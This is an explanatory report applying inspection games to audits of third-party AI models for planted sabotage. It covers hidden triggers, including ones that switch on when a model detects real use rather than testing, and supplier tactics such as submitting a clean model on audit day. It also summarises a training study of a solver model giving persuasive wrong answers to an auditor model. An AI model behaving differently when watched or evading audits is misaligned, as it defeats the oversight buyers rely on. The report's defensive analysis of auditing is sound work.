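# Inspection games and deterrence of sabotage in third-party AI model supply chains

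## Background: third-party models and the idea of an inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party follows rules that it might profit from breaking. The inspector has too little time or money to check everything, and the other party knows this. Game theorists first built inspection games in the 1960s for arms-control treaties, but the games also apply to third-party AI models. Many organisations now run AI models built by others and cannot easily tell whether the builder planted behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions. They can pay for audits, but audits are expensive and may miss planted behaviour. An inspection game helps to work out how often to audit and whether the prospect of an audit would deter a dishonest builder.

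In this report, the supplier is whoever builds, alters, hosts or passes on a model that others use. The buyer is the organisation that uses the model, whether or not it pays. The inspector is whoever audits the model, and may be the buyer, a firm the buyer hires or a public body.

### From base developer to product

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The company that trains a model from scratch, the base developer, can publish the weights so that anyone can download a complete copy, examine it and change it. Or it can keep the weights on its own machines and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets the buyer's software send inputs and receive outputs. An API buyer never holds a copy of the model, and the supplier can change the model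 at any time.

Other suppliers often stand between the base developer and the person who finally types a question. Hidden behaviour can enter at every stage.

| Stage | What happens there | How hidden behaviour could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Trains the model on a very large body of data | Staff choose the data and the training method; outsiders can also leave material where the developer will collect it |
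| Fine-tuner | Trains an existing model further for a task, a language or a customer | The extra training changes the weights again |
| Repackager | Converts the weights to another format, or compresses them to run on cheaper machines (quantisation) | The published copy may differ from the original |
| Hosting service | Runs the model and sells access | The host can run a different model from the one it names, or alter what goes in and comes out |
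| Product company | Builds the model into an app or an internal system | The company's own instructions and connected tools steer the model |

One company may occupy several of these stages. IANS reports in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) that Airbnb told a US congressional inquiry it runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. Alibaba is the base developer, and Airbnb both adapts the model and builds the product. In other cases, groups that few end users have heard of occupy the middle of the chain. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that three organisations that mostly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights.

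The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China pointed out in a joint report of November 2026 that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A buyer who later finds something wrong with the model may have several suppliers to suspect and no record of who changed what.

### Sabotage, defects and open censorship

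A hidden behaviour is conduct built into a model that ordinary use and testing do not reveal, and a trigger is the input or circumstance that switches it on. For example, a company might use a model that ranks job applications sensibly in every trial, but moves any application that mentions one particular training college to the top of the list. The college's name is the trigger. A tester who never tries that name will see nothing wrong, and the personnel department may not notice for years. A trigger can also be a date, a language or some sign that the model is in real use rather than under test.

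Sabotage means that somebody deliberately planted such a behaviour and that it harms the buyer. The ranking model might instead favour the college because its graduates were unusually common among the successful applications in the training data. That would be an unintended defect, though it could do just as much damage. Openly imposed censorship is also distinct from sabotage. Chinese rules oblige public AI services to respect official limits on political speech, and Chinese models often decline to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A buyer may well object, but the rule is public and the buyer can discover the behaviour by asking a few questions.

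The distinction matters for deterrence because a threat works only on someone who has a choice. Fear of an audit may lead a supplier to test its models more carefully, but it cannot make the supplier remove a bias it does not know about. The outputs can look much the same whatever the cause, so an inspector who finds an odd behaviour still has to establish what caused it.

### How much organisations rely on models built by others

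Nobody keeps a register of which models run inside which products, so researchers mostly rely on download counts from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and found that by March 2026 users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times, and European models 163 million times. The Chinese total overtook the American one only in the summer of 2025.

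These totals count every request to the site for a model file, so they only roughly reflect how much a model is used. An automated test system that fetches the same small model repeatedly adds many downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds one. Longpre and colleagues tried to remove automatic traffic by counting at most one download per user per day, and only for models less than a year old. In their count, which also includes image and speech models, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers had 15.8%. Most of the remainder went to individuals and online groups without a clear national base. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share over the past year at 41% in its spring report. The size of the Chinese lead therefore depends heavily on the method, but China is ahead of the United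 States in all three counts.

More recent figures show the same pattern. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, reports that Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026 up to its August report, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba announced a larger figure of 3 billion, which also includes downloads from other sites, in a statement reported by Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

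Adaptations are probably a better sign of reliance than downloads. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese base models underlay 70% of the new fine-tunes and other adaptations uploaded in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. This worldwide figure includes adaptations by Chinese developers, so it overstates how often developers build on a foreign model. According to Hugging Face's summer report, as relayed by Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), most of the open models above 100 billion parameters (weights) that American companies released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. That count includes format conversions and versions tuned for particular chips, which add little of their own. By the end of November, developers had derived more than 170,000 models from Qwen, according to Hugging Face's fall report, as relayed by the news site Ifeng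 (凤凰网) in *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

Scientists rely on the same suppliers. Among research papers that used a single model family, Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Some companies' products depend on Chinese models. Airbnb's customised Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, IANS reported from the congressional inquiry, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs, and it estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. The makers of the coding tool Cursor fine-tuned their Composer model from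 a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

Download counts don't measure the use of hosted APIs, which probably carry most of the traffic. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models make up 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Use of published weights is very concentrated, with 1.5% of the model repositories on Hugging Face accounting for 99.2% of downloads, according to Wallstreetcn. An inspector with a small budget could cover a good part of actual use by auditing a few popular models, provided that the copies people run match the audited ones.

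### From test bans to nuclear safeguards

The first serious attempts at a theory of inspection date from the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of treaty verification, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004). A nuclear test ban was then under negotiation. Seismographs detect both earthquakes and underground explosions, and the two sides disagreed over how many visits a year an inspector could make to tell them apart. In 1962, Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, modeled this as a game in which the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods when a violation could occur, and the violator chooses when to cheat. Dresher assumed that one side's gain was the other's loss. Michael Maschler dropped that assumption in 1966, because an inspector may well prefer compliance to catching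 a violation. He also let the inspector announce his plan in advance.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shifted the field's attention to nuclear material. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes how statistics then became central, after receiving less attention in the test-ban studies. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a plant's books with their measurements. Because no measurement is exact, even an honest plant's books will not balance perfectly, so the inspector has to decide how large a discrepancy justifies an accusation. From about 1985 the work turned to more intrusive agreements, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and to the failures of safeguards in Iraq and North Korea.

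The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement under the treaty aims for timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. The agency defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which someone could make a first nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time allowed for detection depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The basic goals are one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. It is hard to say what would count as a significant quantity in an AI model, where one trigger among billions of weights might be enough.

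### The ticket inspector

The basic concepts of game theory are easiest to see in an example that Avenhaus takes from public transport in Munich. A passenger either buys a ticket at fare f or travels without one. The transport company either checks the passenger, at a cost of e, or does not. A passenger caught without a ticket pays a fine b in place of the fare, and b is larger than both f and e. What each side ends up with is its payoff:

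| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | Company: f − e; passenger: −f | Company: b − e; passenger: −b |
| Company does not check | Company: f; passenger: −f | Company: 0; passenger: 0 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the company never checks, the passenger's best response is to dodge the fare. If passengers always dodge, the company's best response is to check them, since the fine exceeds the cost of checking. If the company always checks, passengers do best to pay. But once everybody pays, checking wastes money, so the company does best to stop, and passengers start dodging again.

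In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. Because the best responses in this game form a cycle, an equilibrium exists only in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with certain probabilities rather than making a fixed choice.

Suppose the company checks each passenger with probability p. Paying costs the passenger the fare f, and dodging costs pb on average, where b is the fine. In equilibrium the two are equal, so p = f/b. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60 (invented figures), the company checks one passenger in twenty. If it checked less often, everyone would dodge, and if it checked more often, nobody would. The passenger's probability of dodging must also make the company indifferent between checking and not checking. A check costs e and brings in b only if the passenger has no ticket, so the dodging rate is e/b. If a check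 costs €1.50, one passenger in forty dodges.

So the control rate depends on the passenger's stakes, and the dodging rate depends on the company's. Cheaper checks would reduce fare-dodging without changing how often the company checks. The ratio f/b is also a simple case of the deterrence threshold, the chance of being caught at which a violation stops being worthwhile, if every check is assumed to succeed. That assumption is reasonable for a missing ticket but much less so for a hidden behaviour in a model.

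The Munich figures only partly matched the theory. According to Avenhaus, the control rate was close to f/b, so in equilibrium the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors. The city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half. Avenhaus attributes part of the shortfall to regular fare-dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors before checking began, so the controls were not random for the people they were meant to catch. A supplier that can tell an auditor's requests from a customer's has the same advantage.

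## Theory: when the chance of an audit deters a supplier

In the Munich game, every check succeeds, but an audit of an AI model can miss a hidden behaviour. The game below adds this possibility to the standard inspection game. It combines standard parts and does not come from a single published paper. The figures in its worked example are invented.

A supplier delivers one model to one buyer, who also acts as the inspector. The supplier delivers either an honest model or a sabotaged one, and the buyer either audits the model or uses it without an audit. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice.

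An honest supplier earns its ordinary profit, which we count as 0. A supplier that gets away with sabotage gains an extra g. If an audit exposes the sabotage, the supplier instead loses L, which covers lost customers, damages and fines. The audit rate a is the probability that the buyer audits, and the detection rate d is the probability that an audit of a sabotaged model finds the sabotage. An audit costs the buyer c. Undetected sabotage causes the buyer harm H, which the buyer avoids by rejecting the model if an audit finds the sabotage. We assume for now that auditors never accuse an honest supplier.

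| | Supplier is honest | Supplier sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer audits | Supplier: 0; buyer: −c | Supplier: (1 − d)g − dL; buyer: −c − (1 − d)H |
| Buyer does not audit | Supplier: 0; buyer: 0 | Supplier: g; buyer: −H |

In the running example, if one unit is $100,000, the supplier would make $1 million from undetected sabotage (g = 10) and lose $4 million from exposure (L = 40). An audit costs $100,000 (c = 1) and has a 50% chance of detecting sabotage (d = 0.5). Undetected sabotage costs the buyer $10 million (H = 100).

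### The deterrence threshold

If the buyer audits with probability a, sabotage comes to light with probability ad. On average, then, sabotage earns the supplier

(1 − ad)g − adL = g − ad(g + L).

Honesty earns 0, so sabotage stops paying when

ad ≥ g/(g + L).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, which is 10/50, or 0.2, in the example. Since an audit finds sabotage only half the time, the buyer has to audit 40% of models to reach that threshold. The supplier's decision depends only on the product *ad*, so auditing 25% of models with a method that finds 80% of sabotage would deter equally well.

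The sum g + L appears because exposure takes away the supplier's gain g and adds the loss L. This is reasonable if the audit happens before the buyer uses the model. If the supplier has already gained from the sabotage by then, for instance because the model has leaked customer data, the supplier loses only L if exposed. The threshold then rises to g/L, which is 0.25 in the example, and the buyer has to audit 50% of models to deter sabotage.

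The treaty literature uses the same idea of deterrence. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter a violation if the inspected party expects to gain less from violating the agreement than from keeping it. Under a condition derived by Avenhaus, a state that has signed an arms-control treaty complies if β, the probability that inspectors miss a violation, is less than 1/(1 + gain/loss). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, β must be below 0.8. The probability of detection must therefore be above 0.2, which agrees with the condition for deterring sabotage by a supplier.

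An audit rate cannot exceed 1, so the chance of exposure can never be higher than d. If d is below g/(g + L), even a buyer who audits every model will not deter the supplier. Suppose the detection rate in the example falls to 0.1. A supplier that faces a certain audit still makes 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 from sabotage. The buyer could make up for weak audits only if the supplier had more to lose. Rearranging the condition with a = 1 gives the smallest loss that deters:

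L ≥ g(1 − d)/d.

When audits find half of all sabotage (d = 0.5), a loss of 10 is enough to deter the supplier. At d = 0.1 the loss has to reach 90, and at d = 0.01 it has to reach 990, or 99 times the gain. A court or a customer can take only a limited amount from a supplier, so audits with a very low detection rate probably cannot deter anyone who stands to gain much.

Researchers can measure d by planting behaviours in models and asking auditors to find them, but this method can't measure g or L. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), the game theorist Akira Okada similarly argues that an inspector who only wants to find violations quickly can plan from technical quantities such as detection probabilities, but anyone asking about deterrence also has to estimate what the other side wants.

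### Why the buyer does not simply audit enough

A buyer who audited 40% of models would deter the supplier, but might not keep auditing at that rate. Every audit of an honest supplier lowers the buyer's payoff by 1, so the best responses form the same cycle as in the Munich game, and the only equilibrium is again mixed.

Let s be the probability that the supplier sabotages the model. Without an audit, the buyer expects to lose sH. With an audit, the buyer pays c and expects to lose s(1 − d)H, because some sabotage gets through. The two are equal when c = sdH, so the sabotage rate in equilibrium is

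s = c/(dH).

In the example this is 1/50, or 0.02. At that rate one audit in a hundred finds sabotage and saves the buyer 100, which exactly pays for the hundred audits. The audit rate has to leave the supplier indifferent too, so it is the threshold divided by the detection rate:

a = g/(d(g + L)) = 0.4.

Few firms decide at random whether to commit sabotage, so it is more natural to treat the probabilities as shares of a population. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) takes the same approach to offenders and inspectors. On this reading, 2% of suppliers in this position sabotage their models, and buyers audit 40% of the models they receive. Auditors find a fifth of the sabotaged models, and the rest, 1.6% of all models, go into use. The average buyer spends 0.4 on audits and loses 1.6 to sabotage, for a total of 2.

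A buyer who never audited would lose the same total if the sabotage rate stayed at 2%, so no single audit leaves the buyer better off on average. Buyers benefit from audits because the prospect of one keeps the sabotage rate at 2% instead of 100%. A buyer who could commit to auditing slightly more than 40% of models would do much better, because the supplier would then have no reason to sabotage any.

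### Where the equilibrium breaks down

The mixed equilibrium exists only if audits are worth their cost to the buyer and strong enough to deter the supplier. If either condition fails, the supplier always sabotages.

| Condition | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Audits cost more than they could save: c > dH | Never audits | Always sabotages |
| Audits are worth their cost but too weak to deter: c < dH and d < g/(g + L) | Always audits | Always sabotages |
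| Audits are worth their cost and strong enough to deter: c < dH and d > g/(g + L) | Audits with probability g/(d(g + L)) | Sabotages with probability c/(dH) |

In the example, the buyer will not audit if an audit costs more than 50. This limit is lower for a small buyer. If a buyer would lose only 1.5 from undetected sabotage, an audit would save at most 0.75 on average, so the buyer will not pay 1 for an audit even if it is sure that the model contains sabotage.

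When audits are weak (d = 0.1, with the other figures unchanged), the buyer audits every model and the supplier sabotages every model. The audits are still worthwhile, since each one costs 1 and saves 10 on average, but they do not deter the supplier. The buyer loses 91 per model. A real buyer who understood this would stop using the supplier's models unless each was worth more than 91 to it. The basic game leaves out this option, which real buyers usually have.

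"Always sabotages" describes a supplier that would gain from sabotage and has no scruples about it. Most suppliers probably don't fit that description. Officials and political scientists have often objected that game theorists assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has just ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what a state would gain or lose by violating the treaty. The same reply applies to a supplier with a good reputation.

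### Cheaper audits and better audits

As with the ticket checks, the buyer's cost of an audit, c, affects only the supplier's behaviour. If c falls from 1 to 0.5, the sabotage rate halves to 0.01, and if c rises to 5, the sabotage rate rises to 0.1. Buyers audit 40% of models in each case. Cheaper audits are worthwhile at lower sabotage rates, so sabotage must be rarer before the buyer no longer gains from auditing.

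With a better detection rate, the buyer needs fewer audits to reach the threshold, and each audit is worth more. The following table varies d and keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Detection rate d | Models audited | Models sabotaged | Sabotaged models that go into use | Buyer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 91 |
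| 0.25 | 80% | 4% | 3.2% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 2% | 1.6% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 1.25% | 1% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0.8% | 1 |

(The last two percentages columns are shares of all models.)

Most of the drop in sabotage occurs as d crosses the threshold of 0.2. Raising d from 0.1 to 0.25 cuts the sabotage rate from 100% to 4%, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 1 only halves the rate. Research on auditing methods therefore deters sabotage most when it raises d past the threshold. The sharpness of the drop is partly an artefact of the game, which gives every supplier the same gain. If gains varied, sabotage would fall more gradually.

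A larger harm H gives the buyer more reason to audit, which lowers the sabotage rate. If H rises tenfold to 1,000, the rate falls to 0.002, but the buyer still loses 1.6 to sabotage on average because each success does ten times the damage. This result assumes that the supplier's gain g stays at 10. A supplier may well gain more from sabotaging a bank than a small shop, and a larger gain raises the threshold. With d = 0.5 and L = 40, even auditing every time fails to deter the supplier once g exceeds 40.

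### The paradox of penalties

The formula for the sabotage rate does not include the loss L, so once the game has a mixed equilibrium, a heavier penalty does not change the rate.

| Loss L | Models audited | Models sabotaged | Sabotaged models that go into use | Buyer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 51 |
| 15 | 80% | 2% | 1.2% | 2 |
| 40 | 40% | 2% | 1.6% | 2 |
| 80 | 22% | 2% | 1.8% | 2 |
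| 190 | 10% | 2% | 1.9% | 2 |

Doubling the penalty L from 40 to 80 lowers the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.11. Buyers respond by auditing 22% of models instead of 40%. Suppliers face a larger penalty but a smaller chance of incurring it, and 2% of them still attempt sabotage. With fewer audits, undetected sabotage rises from 1.6% of models to about 1.8%. The average buyer saves 0.18 on audits and loses the same amount to the additional undetected sabotage.

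Raising the temptation g has the opposite effect, which is equally counterintuitive. If g doubles to 20, buyers audit 67% of models, the sabotage rate stays at 2%, and undetected sabotage falls to 1.3%.

Penalties matter a great deal at the edge of the mixed region. In the table, raising L from 5 to 15 cuts the sabotage rate from 100% to 2%, because an audit that finds half of all sabotage starts to deter once L reaches 10. The paradox applies when a penalty that already deters grows further and buyers can cut back on audits in response, so it doesn't justify giving a supplier a trivial penalty.

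The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in a 1989 article and again in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990). In 1968, the economist Gary Becker had treated crime as a calculation in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and size of the punishment. On that view, as Spengler summarises it, the state can deter crime most efficiently by combining the highest possible penalty with very little detection effort. Tsebelis objected that the police choose the chance of detection and respond to what offenders do, so it is not fixed like the chance of rain. He called the mistake of treating a thinking opponent as part of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy".

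### Replies to Tsebelis

The first replies appeared in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). William Bianco argued that the police and offenders meet repeatedly, so a game played once is the wrong model. Peter Ordeshook argued that two players are too few and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. Tsebelis defended the original analysis. The objections to a single round and to only two players both apply to AI suppliers, who release repeated updates and often serve thousands of buyers.

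Other critics changed the payoffs or the players. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, split the payoffs into components, set their values from empirical studies of criminal justice, and found that harsher punishment may affect offending after all. In Spengler's three-player model of corruption, higher penalties can reduce offending, depending on which player has to pay them. The paradox therefore depends on the details of the game, but its cause remains, because inspectors still save money by inspecting less when they expect fewer violations.

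Ishikawa and Fontanari kept the same payoffs but changed how people decide. In their model, offenders and inspectors compare their results with those of a randomly chosen peer and sometimes copy a peer who did better, rather than calculating an equilibrium. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in an endless cycle, and the average crime rate over a cycle equals the rate in Tsebelis's equilibrium. A heavier penalty does not lower this average, and can make the peaks of the cycle higher.

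Small populations behave differently because chance can permanently eliminate one type of behaviour. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting, with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. Crime almost always died out under very heavy penalties. It also died out when the penalty was barely larger than the gain from crime, and survived most often under penalties in between. When inspectors were extremely rare, the penalty had no effect, and the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start. If crime was initially too rare to make inspection worthwhile, the inspectors stopped inspecting and all the citizens became criminals.

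These simulations are weak evidence that heavy penalties would deter AI suppliers. People in the model can only copy others, so crime cannot return once the last offender has gone. A real supplier could think of sabotage without seeing another supplier do it.

Avenhaus's treaty game also avoids the paradox, because it leaves the cost of inspection out of the payoffs, so the inspectors have no reason to stop when a state complies. If detection is good enough, the state complies in every equilibrium. The formula c/(dH) gives the same result, since it falls to zero as c does. An inspector that has a fixed audit budget and gains nothing by leaving it unspent is much closer to this game than a buyer that pays for each audit. In laboratory experiments, which a later section covers, offenders also respond to penalties more than the mixed equilibrium predicts.

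### The same paradox in AI training

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to two language models in training. The solver answers a question, and the auditor decides whether to challenge the answer. Misconduct is giving a persuasive but wrong answer, and the payoffs are the rewards the developer uses to train each model. Agarwal and colleagues adopt a result they credit to Tsebelis: a larger penalty for the solver reduces auditing in equilibrium, while the solver's rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards.

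Their algebra matches the supplier game. If audits raise no false alarms, the solver behaves when the benefit of misbehaving is less than the audit rate times the detection rate times the difference between its rewards for passing and failing an audit. That difference corresponds to g + L. The developer would like an honest solver and an idle auditor, but no fixed rewards make this an equilibrium if misbehaviour has any benefit. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training.

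Agarwal and colleagues tested this on programming problems with a small Qwen model in both roles. The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well each had worked so far. The share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed at about 60% when the rewards were fixed, and at 62% when only the solver was trained. Part of the improvement came from the solver declining difficult problems. On a separate set of 400 problems, it gave fewer wrong answers than a solver trained with simple fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. The researchers made only one training run for each method, and they did not test the paradox itself by changing the penalty alone.

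A developer can change the rewards of both models, while a buyer has no such power over a supplier but can change what a hired auditor earns. In the supplier game, this matters more than the supplier's penalty. If an audit firm pays the cost c itself and receives a bonus for each case of sabotage it finds, the bonus replaces H in the formula. With a bonus of 20, the sabotage rate in the example is 10%, and with a bonus of 200 it is 1%. An auditor on a flat fee gains nothing by finding sabotage and may save money by doing a superficial job. However, an auditor who earns more from accusations may make false ones, and Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Luciano Andreozzi in which rewarding inspectors shifts the rate of violations in unexpected directions.

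### What the basic game takes for granted

The buyer in the basic game knows what the supplier would gain from sabotage. A real buyer has to guess, and planning for the average gain is risky. Suppose suppliers' gains range evenly from 0 to 20, with the average still 10. A buyer who audits 40% of models exposes sabotage with probability 0.2, and sabotage is then worthwhile for every supplier whose gain is above 10, which is half of them. To bring the sabotage rate down to 2%, the buyer would have to audit about 66% of models. Uncertainty about gains also does not make heavier penalties a reliable deterrent. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyzes a game in which offenders' gains differ, and finds that stronger punishment can shrink the range of monitoring that an inspector is willing to carry out so much that deterrence falls.

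Deterrence also depends on L, the supplier's loss if the sabotage is exposed. A company with a valuable brand and many customers has a lot to lose, but someone who uploads a model under an invented name can drop the name and start again. If L is only 1 for such an uploader and the gain from sabotage is 10, the threshold is 0.91, which an audit that finds half of all sabotage cannot reach. A supplier acting for a government may have a lot to lose, but the government could compensate it.

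With only one supplier, it is clear who planted the behaviour and who will bear the loss if caught. In a real supply chain, several companies may have altered the model. Even within one company, the person who gains from sabotage may be an employee who would lose a job, while the company would lose its customers. The company's L gives it a reason to watch its staff, but the employee weighs a different and perhaps much smaller loss.

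The threshold is the same if a supplier can sabotage one update after another until an audit exposes it, with the same chance of exposure q each time. Ignoring any preference for early profits, its total expected profit is ((1 − q)g − qL)/q, which is positive exactly when a single act of sabotage pays. Repetition matters mainly through its effect on L, the loss from exposure. A supplier that expects years of honest business with a buyer would lose all of it if exposed, while one that is about to close down or leave the market has very little to lose.

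## Theory: announced audits, false alarms and limited inspections

In the basic game, the buyer and the supplier each choose without knowing the other's choice. The buyer does much better if it commits to an audit rate first and tells the supplier what it is. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, a kind of Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Except where a published model is named, the calculations below again combine standard parts. They use the running example's invented figures: a gain of 10 from sabotage (g), a loss of 40 from exposure (L), a detection rate of 0.5 (d), an audit cost of 1 (c) and a harm of 100 (H).

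### Committing to an audit rate

Suppose the buyer announces the share of models it will audit and cannot go back on it. If the share is below 40%, the supplier does best to sabotage every model, and if it is above 40%, the supplier does best to stay honest. At exactly 40% the supplier is indifferent. The buyer could settle the matter by auditing very slightly more, so theorists usually treat the supplier as honest at that point. The buyer then loses nothing to sabotage and pays only for the audits, at an average cost of

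ac = (c/d) × g/(g + L) = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

Without commitment, the average cost is c/d, or 2. The buyer audits 40% of models in both cases, but the commitment stops the 2% of suppliers who would otherwise have attempted sabotage. The supplier earns 0 on average either way.

Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. A heavier penalty still leads the buyer to audit less, but no supplier exploits the reduced auditing, so the buyer keeps the whole saving.

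| Loss L | Models audited | Buyer's average cost without commitment | Buyer's average cost with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80% | 2 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 40% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 22% | 2 | 0.22 |
| 190 | 10% | 2 | 0.1 |

Small buyers also gain from commitment. The buyer that would lose only 1.5 from sabotage, and so never audits in the basic game, would commit to a policy that costs 0.4 and prevents that loss. However, commitment cannot make up for audits that are too weak to deter sabotage.

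Announcing too low an audit rate is much worse for the buyer than announcing too high a rate. A buyer committed to auditing 41% of models loses 0.41, while a buyer committed to 39% faces certain sabotage and loses about 81. Since a real buyer can only guess the supplier's gain from sabotage, it should leave a generous margin. Announcing a rate of 60% raises the buyer's loss only to 0.6 and deters any supplier whose gain is below about 17.

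Maschler's 1966 treaty study already contained the main result. Von Stengel (2016) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games* that the inspector commits to essentially the same random plan as before, but the other side now complies for as long as inspections remain. The inspector gains only because it prefers compliance to catching a violation. Announcing the best random plan neither helps nor hurts the inspector in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

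*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies the same idea to audits within organisations, such as a hospital checking whether employees have looked at patient records without good reason. The hospital can inspect only one of many possible targets, so it commits to a probability of inspecting each one and to a level of punishment. Heavy fines can hurt the hospital too, by making the workplace fearful and less productive. Similarly, a buyer that bans a supplier has to replace the model. Blocki and colleagues compare a good audit policy to a good cryptographic algorithm, which should remain secure even when everyone knows how it works.

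Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose treating AI oversight as a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender with limited resources commits to a random pattern of protection and an attacker observes the pattern before picking a target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used these games to schedule patrols. Kim and colleagues suggest three uses in AI: checking training data and human feedback for deliberate corruption, dividing a limited number of reviewers among fields such as medicine and coding, and deciding which model to trust with which task. They concede that attackers rarely see the whole audit policy, but they defend assuming that attackers do see it as cautious, since a policy that works against a well-informed attacker probably also works against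 an ignorant one. The paper sets out a research programme and does not test these ideas on real audits. It also leaves open how to estimate the payoffs, which for a supplier are g and L.

Announcing an audit policy does not always improve compliance. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a company that must remove people's data from a trained model on request (machine unlearning). Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do it badly. The auditor always does better overall by announcing its level of inspection. But if it cares enough about money (fines minus audit costs) relative to compliance, it announces a lower level than it would have chosen without an announcement, and the company removes the data less thoroughly. The auditor collects the fines and so profits from violations it detects, a motive that a buyer who bears the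 harm and collects no fines does not have.

### What makes an announcement credible

Once the supplier believes the announcement and stays honest, the buyer is as tempted to skip audits as in the basic game. A supplier that expects this will not believe the announcement, so the buyer needs a way to commit itself to the audits it announces.

One option is a random device that the supplier can check. Von Stengel describes Maschler's inspector as using a "roulette wheel" that calls for an inspection with a verifiable probability in each period. A buyer could use a public lottery draw in the same way, publishing in advance which numbers would trigger an audit. The buyer would also have to show afterwards that the audit took place and was done properly. Paying an audit firm a year in advance would also help, because skipping an audit would then save the buyer no money.

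The law can also fix the audit schedule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that India's data protection rules require an annual independent audit of organisations legally classed as significant handlers of personal data. This requirement doesn't ensure that the audits are done well, and the book argues that the detection rate within each yearly cycle matters more than the cycle itself.

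An inspector without legal backing may still keep checking to protect its reputation. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a receiver whose checks are public and a sender whose conduct stays hidden unless the receiver checks. The sender thinks the receiver may be the kind that always checks. A single skipped check would show that it isn't, so the receiver has a reason to keep checking even when it expects to find nothing. In equilibrium, checks become less frequent as the sender builds up a record of honesty. That saves money, but a patient supplier might behave well for years to reach the period of light inspection. The mechanism also requires everyone to see the checks, so it suits a public regulator or a very large buyer better than a firm that audits in private.

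Random audits are hard to verify because a long gap between them could be due to chance or neglect. With fixed dates, everyone notices a missed audit. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an inspector trying to keep a firm compliant over a long relationship, and finds that predictable inspections achieve the highest compliance in the inspector's best equilibrium. In the model, compliance is a lasting condition, so the firm cannot become compliant just for the day of an inspection. A supplier that can send a clean model on the audit date and a sabotaged one a week later would easily defeat a fixed schedule.

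### False alarms

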